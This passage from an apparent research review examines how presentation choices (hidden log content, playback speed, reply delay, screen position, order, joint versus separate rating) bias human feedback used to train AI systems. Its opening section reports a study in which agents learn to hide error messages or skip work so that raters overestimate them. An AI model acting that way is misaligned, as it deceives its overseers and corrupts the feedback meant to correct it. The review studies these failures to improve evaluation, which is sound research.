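Software agents pose the same problem without a camera. A rater may see only a log of the agent's work, which leaves out some of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. They assumed that raters fill the gaps with guesses and then compare the two attempts by their expected value. To such a rater, an attempt appears to be worth

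$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here $o$ is what the rater sees, $s$ is one possible account of what really happened, $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to that account, and $G(s)$ is the account's true value. Ordinary training assumes that raters saw everything, so the reward model learns the apparent value, and the agent then learns to maximize it.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and has to decide whether to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attempt succeeds half the time. Compared with stopping after Python, a success is worth 5 points and a failure costs 1. The agent has three options:

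- It can install NumPy quietly, which prints an error after a failure and nothing after a success.
- It can install NumPy with a detailed log, which proves a success but costs 1 point because the user does not want to read it.
- It can skip NumPy, which prints nothing.

A log that doesn't mention NumPy could therefore mean a quiet success or no attempt. A trusting rater puts the chance of success at 90%, while a suspicious rater puts it at 10%.

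| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value to a trusting rater | Apparent value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting rater values the silent log at 90% of 5 points, or 4.5. Skipping NumPy always produces that log, so it averages 4.5. Installing quietly produces the log half the time and an error the other half, so it averages 1.75. The trusting rater therefore teaches the agent to skip installing NumPy, while the suspicious rater teaches it to produce the unwanted log.

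The verdict switches when the rater gives success a 30% chance. The quiet installation is actually the best choice, but skipping looks better at every level of trust because it never risks a visible error.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better by making raters overestimate its work more. They call the second overjustification, where the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. They proved that the agent must show at least one of these failures if the same events always produce the same display and training on such feedback leads to behavior that looks best but isn't.

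In another of their examples, the agent can suppress error messages while installing graphics software. If users would mind a hidden failure 1 point more than a visible one, training favors hiding failures unless raters suspect a hidden failure in more than 83% of the logs that don't mention the installation.

One remedy is to have the reward model account for what raters can see and what they probably assume about the rest. In simulations of the NumPy example, the agent then chose the quiet installation with both the trusting and the suspicious rater. The remedy produced the best behavior in three of the four tests across the two examples, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the raters' choices did not contain enough information to rule that out. A team would also need to know what its raters believe, which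 may vary from person to person.

Changing the display would be simpler in the NumPy case. If a successful quiet installation printed one short line, raters could tell it from a skipped installation, and the best choice would look best to them.

All the raters in these tests were programs that followed the formula exactly, so the results show what happens if people reason this way, but not how often they do. In the robot hand case, the same problem occurred with human raters.

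### Playback speed

Slow motion lets a rater see details that would otherwise pass too quickly, but it can also make an action look more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion were more likely to see the act as intentional. In the murder case, the researchers estimated that slow motion would roughly quadruple the odds of all 12 jurors starting deliberations in favor of a first-degree murder verdict.

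This happened partly because viewers felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, watching the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Raters comparing AI behavior usually judge which agent did better, not what it intended, so the effect may be weaker there. It seems most likely to matter when they judge whether an agent caused harm deliberately or carelessly, or whether a robot's sudden swerve was skillful or lucky.

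Speed is also sometimes part of the task. Christiano and colleagues told raters that the simulated Cheetah should run to the right as fast as possible. If one clip played at normal speed and the other at half speed, raters would choose the wrong runner whenever the slowed one was actually faster, but less than twice as fast. Playing both clips at the same speed prevents that error. Slowing both may still bias the comparison, because it could hide one robot's jerkiness while doing little for a robot that already moves smoothly.

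### How long an answer takes to appear

In chat comparisons, speed means how quickly each model replies. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, list differences in reply speed as a possible source of bias on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They suggest that users may see faster answers as more fluent or reliable and judge slower ones more harshly, but they did not measure either effect.

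compar:IA shows both answers together once both are ready. A slow model therefore delays the other model's answer too, which should make it harder for users to blame one model for the wait. Users are probably more likely to blame the slower model on sites where each answer appears as it is written, because they can see which one finishes first.

Faster replies may not be better. An experiment with a customer-service chatbot gives some support to Lambert's suggestion that a very quick reply may seem less intelligent. *Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch et al., 2018) compared near-instant replies with replies delayed according to their complexity. People who got the delayed replies found the chatbot more humanlike and were more satisfied with the conversation. But each person used only one version, and the chatbot was much simpler than current ones, so the result may not apply to votes between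 two modern models.

Researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of speed from existing votes, because a faster model may also write better or worse answers. A site could instead store pairs of finished answers and add a random delay to one answer in each pair. Any change in how often an answer won would then be due to the delay, not the quality of the writing.

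## Does it matter whether two behaviors appear side by side or in turn, and which comes first?

Readers miss little when two chatbot answers appear side by side, because the text stays still while they read both and go back to check details. Videos are harder to compare. Raters can miss part of one clip while watching the other if both play at once, and they have to compare the second clip with their memory of the first if the clips play in turn.

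### What each display asks of a rater

People see fine detail only at the center of their gaze, in an area about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. When two clips play side by side, they therefore look back and forth, and one clip is always at the edge of their vision. If a rater spends half the time watching each of two robots and one robot's foot slips for a fifth of a second, there is roughly a 50% chance that the rater is looking at the other robot. The rater would probably notice a fall anyway, because people notice large movements at the edge of vision, but may miss a small slip. If the rater looks back and forth at different moments on each viewing, a second viewing raises the chance of catching the slip to 75%, and a third raises it to 88%.

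A rater who watches two clips in turn can follow every moment of both, but may have forgotten details of the first by the time the second ends. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025), a study of how to test compressed pictures, describes the same trade-off between relying on short-term memory in sequential displays and on rapid eye movements in side-by-side ones.

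Replaying clips can cancel the time saved by showing them side by side. In the earlier example, a rater took 12 seconds to get oriented and watch two 5-second clips in turn. Watching them side by side would take seven seconds, but replaying the pair once would bring the total to 12, with the same five seconds spent looking at each robot. Side-by-side displays make it easy to check one feature, such as posture, in both robots almost at once, so they should work better for differences that last throughout the clip. Sequential displays should work better for brief events, because the rater can more easily follow a single movement from start to finish.

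### Experiments that compared the two displays

Most of the direct evidence comes from research on shopping and other everyday choices. In *Choosing One at a Time?* (2017), Basu and Savani gave people sets of options in which one was objectively the best. People who saw all the options together were more likely to choose it than people who saw them one by one. Basu and Savani favored the explanation that people think about options in more depth when they see them together.

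This supports showing text answers side by side, where readers can study both for as long as they need. It is weaker support for showing videos side by side, because videos, unlike product descriptions, change while the viewer looks away, and because remembering one clip is easier than remembering several products.

Seeing options in turn can also change how people feel about their choice. *Eternal Quest for the Best* (Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar, 2013) reports laboratory and field experiments in which people who saw options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice and less committed to it than people who saw them all at once. In one experiment, which Parameswaran describes on a market-research blog, people read about five gourmet chocolates, either one at a time or all at once, then chose one to taste and answered questions about it.

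People who see options in turn are less satisfied with their choice because they imagine a better option and hope it will come next. Mogilner and colleagues found this lower satisfaction whichever option people chose, even when they could go back to earlier options and had the same information as people who saw all the options at once.

This effect matters less when people compare AI behavior. A reward model learns from which clip the rater chose, not from how satisfied the rater was with it, and a rater who knows there are only two clips has no reason to hope for a third. The effect is more likely to matter if the rater also scores the chosen clip or can reject both.

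Police lineups provide another direct test. In *Improving Eyewitness Identifications from Lineups* (1985), Lindsay and Wells staged a theft and asked witnesses to find the thief among six photographs. Some witnesses saw all six together. Others saw them one at a time and had to say yes or no before seeing the next. When the thief was not in the lineup, 43% of the first group picked the innocent suspect, compared with 17% of the second. When he was, 58% of the first group and 50% of the second identified him.

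Witnesses who see all the photographs in a lineup together may pick whoever looks most like the thief, even if nobody matches well. Later researchers disputed whether showing the photographs in turn makes witnesses more accurate or only more reluctant to pick anyone. Raters comparing two AI behaviors face a similar decision when they can answer "both bad", and a side-by-side display might make them more likely to pick a winner even when both behaviors fail. But Lindsay and Wells changed the question as well as the display, since only the witnesses who saw the photographs in turn had to judge each one separately, so their result does not isolate the effect of layout.

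None of these experiments used video or AI behavior. A direct test would show people the same pairs of robot clips side by side and in turn, then check which format more often led them to choose the clip with the higher true reward.

### Controls that combine the two displays

Engineers who test video quality show versions both side by side and in turn, and often add controls or rules that reduce the drawbacks. In *FVV Live* (2020), a study of a system that creates new camera views of a scene, viewers compared two versions of a video side by side on a television. The versions played in sync, and viewers sat far enough back to see both without moving their heads, though they still had to move their eyes. Each of the 30 pairs appeared twice, with the sides swapped the second time. The test took about 16 minutes, or 16 seconds per showing, including the vote.

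*Perceptual quality comparison between single-layer and scalable videos* (2012) showed the two versions one after the other, separated by a gray interval. Viewers could replay the pair as often as they liked before voting, so they relied less on memory. Each pair also appeared twice, but the software randomized the order. If it randomized each showing independently, about half the pairs would have appeared in the same order both times. Reversing the order for the second showing, as in *FVV Live*, avoids this.

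A phone screen has little room for two videos side by side. In *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices* (2018), raters also saw the videos in turn. One video had the quality setting under test, and the other was a reference of known quality. After each answer, the software raised or lowered the reference's quality, until raters were equally likely to choose either video. It then used the reference's quality at that point as its estimate of the tested video's quality.

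With this method, a position effect can cause a measurement error. If the reference always came second and raters favored the second video when in doubt, the votes would split evenly only when the reference was slightly worse than the tested video. The software would then underestimate the tested video's quality.

*Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) used two separate screens. Viewers had to hold down a key at least once per pair to see the undamaged original on both screens. They then chose the test video that looked more like the original, with no time limit. When the experiment compared a near screen with a far one, it tested the near screen on both the left and the right to reduce any bias toward one side or one screen.

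An original video gives viewers a fixed standard, so they don't have to rely only on comparing the two test videos. AI behavior usually has no equivalent. A recording of an expert doing the task could serve as one, but raters might then reward imitation of the expert and reject a better method that looked different.

### Switching between two pictures in the same place

Another solution is to show both pictures in the same place and let the viewer switch between them. In *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images*, people held down a button to switch between an original image and a compressed copy, then rated the damage from 0 to 100. Viewers can keep their eyes on one spot and see the two versions with very little delay between them. The software allowed at most two switches per second, because faster switching makes the image flicker, which exaggerates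 small differences.

The researchers did not compare switching with the other two displays. They also discarded 104 of the 179 batches of ratings because people did badly on trap questions, which included an obviously damaged image and an exact copy of the original. Many of the discarded batches were about as accurate as random clicking. This is common in online studies of subtle differences, but it shows that providing good viewing controls does not ensure that people use them.

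Switching works for still images because only the damage changes from one to the other. But when two robots act differently, almost the whole picture changes with every switch. Switching should suit pairs of generated videos with the same overall motion, though.

### Synchronized playback for generated videos

In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 60 experts to evaluate prompt enhancers, software that expands a short request into detailed instructions for a video generator. The experts compared the enhanced instructions and the videos made from them. When comparing videos, they could play both in sync, play either one alone, or replay them. They could also change their answers before submitting.

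With these controls, a rater can watch each video alone to follow the action, then play both together to check a difference. Separate playback also makes sound easier to judge, because the two soundtracks don't overlap. The experiment did not test whether the controls improved the answers.

When agents work at different speeds, synchronized clips can be aligned at the start or at a shared event. If clips of two robots start together, the rater can see which robot finishes first, but one may be lifting a cup while the other is still reaching for it. Aligning the clips at the moment each robot touches the cup makes the grasps easier to compare but the difference in speed harder to see. The better choice depends on whether raters are judging speed or technique.

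Clips of different lengths cause a similar problem. When one ends, the rater is likely to watch the other, and if the shorter clip freezes on its last frame, that robot's final position stays visible for longer. Cutting the clips to equal length avoids this, though it may remove the end of the longer attempt.

### Top or bottom

The largest measured position effect in human judgments of AI output comes from a coding tool. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free add-on for a popular code editor. While a programmer types, it suggests two continuations from different AI models, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and the tool counts each acceptance as a vote. A programmer who likes neither can keep typing.

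Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes, and they chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The tool placed the models at random, so if position had no effect, the top suggestion should have won about half the time.

Programmers may choose the top suggestion more often partly because its key, Tab, is easier to press than Shift+Tab, the shortcut for the bottom one, and because they already use Tab to accept suggestions in other tools. Chi and colleagues found that people took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion and nine to choose the bottom one, and concluded that choosing the top was not automatic. But six seconds may be just long enough to read the top suggestion and decide it is good enough, so the figure does not show that people compared the two.

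The similarity of the suggestions is a better clue. People who chose the bottom one took longer when the two were more alike, as one would expect if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not. This makes sense, because a programmer who wants to get on with the job has little reason to read a second suggestion if the first is good enough. The effect would probably be smaller for a paid rater told to read both.

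*Copilot Arena*, an earlier LMArena post about the same tool, gave the top suggestion's share as 82%. LMArena also reported that position did not affect all models equally. When suggestions appeared at the top, people accepted those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash at similar rates, 86.7% and 85%. At the bottom, they accepted Sonnet's nearly twice as often as Flash's, 23.4% of the time compared with 12.8%.

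A simple explanation could be that some votes go to the top suggestion whatever it contains, and the rest follow a fair comparison. If so, the share of automatic votes is the difference between a model's acceptance rates in the top and bottom positions, which is 63% for Sonnet and 72% for Gemini Flash. Sonnet would then have won 64% of its remaining votes, and Gemini Flash 46%. Real behavior is surely more complicated, but the calculation shows how most votes could carry no information about quality while the rest still separate a stronger model from a weaker one.

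Randomizing which model appears on top keeps the position from favoring either model overall, but votes that automatically go to the top still carry no information about which model is better. If 72% of votes are automatic and the rest are split evenly between the two positions, the top wins 86% of the time, as in the published data. Suppose a model would win 73% of fair comparisons, a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. With random placement, it gets half of the automatic votes and 73% of the others, so it wins 56% overall. The estimated gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.26, and detecting it takes roughly 13 times as many votes.

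### Left or right

The effect was much smaller when people had to spend time with every option. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots at the same time, each in its own panel. They spent at least two minutes on the conversations, then ranked the chatbots. They did this four times, on different kinds of topic.

The researchers placed the chatbots at random, so each panel should have held the favorite 25% of the time. The shares, from left to right, were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%. Only the rightmost panel had a significant advantage, with odds of holding the favorite 1.19 times those of the leftmost panel. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about six times in a thousand.

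The effect of panel position is small, but it could matter in a close contest. The study's two best chatbots were a version trained on everyone's past ratings and a version that also adapted to each user. Their odds of being the favorite were 1.6 and 1.7 times those of the standard chatbot, a gap of about 6% that was not significant. Moving a chatbot from the leftmost panel to the rightmost had a larger effect than that. The effect was also slightly larger than that of adding 100 characters to the chatbot's side of the conversation, which raised the odds by 15%.

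AI judges are unreliable for estimating the size or direction of this effect. When GPT-4o simulated the participants and held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people prefer the option on the right because of how left-to-right readers direct their attention. A much older experiment, described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), found a stronger preference in the same direction. Shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and from left to right the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When asked for their reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect.

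Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the last pair. If so, shoppers favored the rightmost pair because they saw it last. They denied that position had influenced them, so asking people who compare AI behavior whether the layout influenced them may not reveal that it did.

| Study | Display | Expected share for each place | Share for the favored place |
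|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Two code suggestions, one above the other | 50% | 86% (top) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four chatbots in separate panels | 25% | 28.6% (rightmost) |
| Nisbett and Wilson | Four identical pairs of stockings in a row | 25% | 40% (rightmost) |

The studies differ in too many ways for us to explain the gaps between these numbers. Programmers could save effort by taking the first suggestion, while the chatbot users had to talk to all four chatbots before ranking them. The stockings differed only in position, so shoppers' choices show how strong a position effect can be when the options are equal in quality.

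### First or second

Order can affect how people compare two things even when the things are identical. In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Gustav Fechner found that when people lifted two equal weights in turn, which one they judged heavier tended to depend on the order. Psychologists call this the time-order error.

In a longer series, the favored position can vary. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Mantonakis and colleagues had people taste two to five samples of wine and choose their favorite. All the samples were the same wine. People tended to choose the first one, but in longer series, those who knew more about wine also tended to choose the last. One explanation is that people compare each new wine with their current favorite, and that experts search longer for something better. Position may therefore affect experienced raters differently from beginners, and not necessarily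 less.

The direction of comparison may also depend on what the two behaviors have in common. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky showed that comparing A with B can give a different result from comparing B with A. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. When people compare one item with another, they tend to focus on the features of the first.

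In *The Influence of Unique Features and Direction of Comparison on Preferences*, Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) found that people choosing between two options described in turn tended to compare the second with the first, and so gave more weight to features that only the second option had. They therefore favored the second option when the two shared their bad features and each had its own good ones, and the first when the two shared their good features and each had its own bad ones.

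Suppose a rater watches clips of two robots, one after the other. Both robots clear a table slowly, but the first stacks the plates neatly and the second wipes the table afterward. Having just watched the second clip, the rater may give more weight to the wiping than to the stacking and choose the second robot. Now suppose both robots work quickly, but the first drops a fork and the second spills some water. The rater may give more weight to the spill than to the dropped fork and choose the first robot.

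The two effects can cancel out. If each strength adds 1 point in the first clip and 1.5 in the second, and each fault subtracts the same amounts, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the second clip will win 62% of the time when the robots differ in their strengths and 38% of the time when they differ in their faults. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the second clip will win half the time overall. A team that checked only the total would conclude that order had no effect, although it affected every pair.

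This could distort an agent's apparent progress if the software always showed its newer attempt second. Raters would be too hard on the newer attempt early in training, when most attempts fail in different ways, and too generous later, when most succeed in different ways. This prediction extrapolates from written descriptions to video. Showing the newer clip first half the time would prevent the problem.

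### Raters who favor one side

An even split can also hide differences between people. If half the raters always choose the left clip and the other half always choose the right, each side gets 50% of the votes, but none of the votes reflects quality. Some null results may arise this way, while others probably reflect careful judgment. In PRISM-X, the first three panels had nearly equal shares, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no position effect in a study of joint and separate judgments.

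Shao and colleagues therefore tested each expert separately for position effects. They randomized the sides for every comparison and removed all the judgments of any expert who significantly favored the left or the right. They did not report how many experts they removed.

Such a test can easily miss a moderate preference for one side. Each expert judged about 80 pairs. If there were no ties, an expert would have to choose the same side at least 50 times to fail the test at the usual 5% threshold. An expert who chose the left 60% of the time would have only a little over a one-in-three chance of failing. About two of 60 experts with no side preference would also fail by chance.

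The experts could also answer "both good" or "both bad". These options give raters an alternative to choosing their usual side when they can't see a difference, so they may reduce position effects. Copilot Arena had neither option, and a programmer who found both suggestions equally useful still had to accept one to use it.

Removing a rater also throws away their answers to easy pairs, which they would probably have judged the same way with the sides reversed. Showing a few pairs twice, with the sides swapped, would separate those answers from the ones that depended on position.

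## Do people reach the same verdict when they judge each behavior alone?

A rater who watches two clips in turn still has to compare them, which psychologists call joint evaluation. A team can instead use separate evaluation, where raters score each behavior on its own and the team works out the winner from the scores. Experiments from the 1990s show that the two methods can pick different winners. This would not happen if raters simply reported preferences they already had.

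### Why a torn cover matters more on its own

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw and priced both dictionaries, while others saw and priced only one.

Students who saw two dictionaries together offered more for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for the smaller one that looked new. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $20 for the bigger one and $24 for the smaller one. The $4 gap is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But chance would produce such a large shift in preference between seeing both and seeing only one less than one time in a thousand.

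Hsee attributes this to differences in evaluability, which is how easily people can judge a feature without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by its cover, while those who see both learn that one has twice as many entries and give the number of entries more weight.

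The same thing happened when 112 students set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

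Raters may judge an AI system's work in a similar way. Suppose one program handles 20 kinds of faulty input but has untidy code, while another handles 10 and has neat code. A rater who sees only one program may not know whether 10 or 20 is a lot, and so will score it largely on neatness.

### Giving raters something to judge by

If raters don't know enough to judge a feature on its own, a team can give them the missing information. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players, one that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion and another that held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Hsee told all the students that less distortion was better, but told only some of them that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

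| What students saw | Price for better sound, 5 discs | Price for worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the range | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't given the range, the player they preferred depended on whether they saw one or both. Giving them the range eliminated this reversal, because students who saw only one player could then tell that 0.01% was near the bad end.

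In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. With no other information, students gave an applicant who scored 1,100 an average of 5.1 and one who scored 1,400 an average of 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Students who knew only that the average score was 1,250 rated applicants with high scores above those with low scores, but rated 1,300 and 1,400 almost the same.

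A rater who has never watched a robot fold a shirt can't tell whether 40 seconds is fast or slow, and so is in the same position as the students with no information. Seeing a very bad attempt and a very good one would help. Kharyal and colleagues did something similar when they described the one-legged robot's worst and best behavior to their raters.

Comparison with human work can also help people rate text. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer found that crowd workers who rated each story on its own failed to distinguish a language model's stories from human ones. Their ratings improved when they saw the model's story alongside a human one. English teachers could tell the difference without the comparison, which fits Hsee's account, because teachers already know what good writing looks like. Language models were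 much weaker then, so the result is better evidence of how people rate text than of how well AI writes.

When people judge options separately, they can even give a lower rating to the one that offers more. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge a set of 24 intact dishes, a larger set with the same 24 plus seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones, or both. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favorably, but those who saw both favored the larger one. By analogy, an AI research assistant that finds 31 useful articles and a few irrelevant ones might get a lower rating than one that finds 24 useful articles and no irrelevant ones, when each is rated alone. The lower rating might be justified, because irrelevant articles waste the reader's time, whereas the owner of the dishes can throw the broken ones away.

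### When comparison exaggerates a difference

Seeing two options together can also make a difference look more important than it is. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their poems on campus. Some students considered four possible sales figures together and rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they expected each to make them. The others considered only one figure.

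| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures together | Happiness, one figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them much happier than 80. Students who considered only one figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240. Both groups saw a clear difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, though those who compared the figures underestimated it. Comparison exaggerated differences of degree, but not the difference between failure and success. The bias also disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's letter grades, which students can easily judge alone.

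In an experiment with real rewards, some students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of these students, 65% chose the failure and the bigger chocolate. Other students were given one option without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated their experience 2.4 if they wrote about a success and −0.7 if they wrote about a failure. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

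Later evidence is mixed. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They confirmed the result for book sales but not a similar result for tasks involving lists of positive or negative words.

If distinction bias affects raters, it could matter for chatbots, because raters compare two answers while most users see only one. Suppose one answer gives 12 tips for saving money and the other gives 8 equally good ones. Users might be just as happy with either, but if 95% of raters choose the longer list, the Bradley–Terry model will give it a lead of about 3 points. The model treats near-unanimous votes as a large difference in quality, even if raters merely found a small difference easy to see. A chatbot trained on such votes might learn to add tips and drop something users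 would notice, such as a clear explanation.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, they had four language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to be wordier, more confident or more flattering and had the models judge again. The rewriting changed the models' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer alone.

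One reason may be that the models rarely declared a tie when they compared answers. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, they gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. However, scores that seldom change may miss small but real improvements. These results also may not apply to people, since GPT-4o's position effect did not match people's in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

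### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

When studies of AI feedback switch from ratings to comparisons, most change both how many behaviors the rater sees and how the rater answers, so they can't show which change matters. Hsee always asked people for a price and changed only how many options they saw.

The best-known study is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used Alpaca, an early open chatbot far weaker than current models. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in 500 pairs, choosing either answer or "equal". Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' judgments per item, converted the scores into winners and ties, and checked whether the two formats led to the same verdict.

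People's verdicts differed for 59.4% of pairs. In their text, Bansal and colleagues give 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, which did the same task, but their tables show they swapped the two numbers.

Most disagreements between the two formats involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. People picked opposite winners in the two formats in only 14.2% of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

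Raters using the same format also disagreed a lot. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit if only one side said "equal". Under the same scoring rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person.

That does not rule out a format effect. Combining three workers' judgments should cancel some individual errors, so two panels using the same format would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. But verdicts from the two formats matched exactly in only 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% or so expected from completely unrelated verdicts, given how often each format produced a tie.

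Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which workers saw two answers together and scored both from 1 to 7. This kept the scale the same and changed only the display, as Hsee had. The winners still differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of pairs. This test has the same weakness, because nobody knows how often a second round of separate scores would have produced different winners from the first.

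The workers' explanations do not reveal a consistent cause. Bansal and colleagues write in their summary that people rated denser answers higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing. But in one of their examples, workers who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while workers who rated it alone marked it down for being dense.

### Did the format change which model won?

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new questions, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate over picking an answer at random.

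| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 percentage points | 5.0 percentage points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

The reward model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when people compared responses, but slightly behind when they rated each response alone. The 0.7-point gap in the ratings is effectively a tie, because with 553 questions each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four percentage points. A developer who saw only the ratings would have missed the lead that appeared in comparisons and had no reason to prefer either reward model.

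### When the same people use both formats

A better test has the same people judge the same answers in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The students rated single answers from 1 to 5. In separate sessions, with the items reshuffled, they chose the better answer in each pair or said neither was better. Two students judged each pair.

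| | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the two formats | Different people | The same people |
| Same verdict in both | 41% | 60% |
| Winner in one, tie in the other | 45% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 12% |

Each student gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time, on average. Two students using the same format agreed 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with comparisons. On a chance-adjusted scale, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, students scored 0.50 with themselves across formats, while pairs of students scored 0.38 with ratings and 0.40 with comparisons. Verdicts therefore varied somewhat more between students than between formats.

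Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produced better data than ratings. When they also took into account how far apart the students' judgments were, agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. This challenges the usual argument that people make comparisons more consistently. Christiano and colleagues had found that people were more consistent when making comparisons, but their study used clips of robots and games.

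Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, because most of the answers that sharply divided students in one format did not in the other. But with only two students per item, one careless judgment can create a sharp disagreement, so the divisive items might also change if the students repeated the same format.

Neither study reported having raters repeat the same format, so we can't tell from the 60% how much changing the format mattered. If students repeating a format would have matched their earlier verdicts 62% of the time, the change made almost no difference, but if they would have matched 90% of the time, it changed nearly a third of their verdicts.

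### Where comparisons agreed better

The strongest recent evidence in favor of comparisons comes from art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three types. The experts scored 50 paintings of their type from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brushwork and composition. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in 612 pairs on the same qualities.

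The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict expert is strict with both paintings.

To compare the formats, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's scores into winners and ties for the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when the verdicts came from their scores. An expert's general strictness can't explain this gap, because it lowers both scores in a pair equally and the conversion removes it. One possible cause is that experts had only five scores to choose from, so they often had to give the same score to two paintings of slightly different quality.

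Practice may be another cause. The experts always made the comparisons after they had studied and scored every painting, and each painting appeared in about 24 pairs. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took 7. Many more experts could have rated the paintings in the extra hundred hours, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a larger panel's average scores would have been as reliable.

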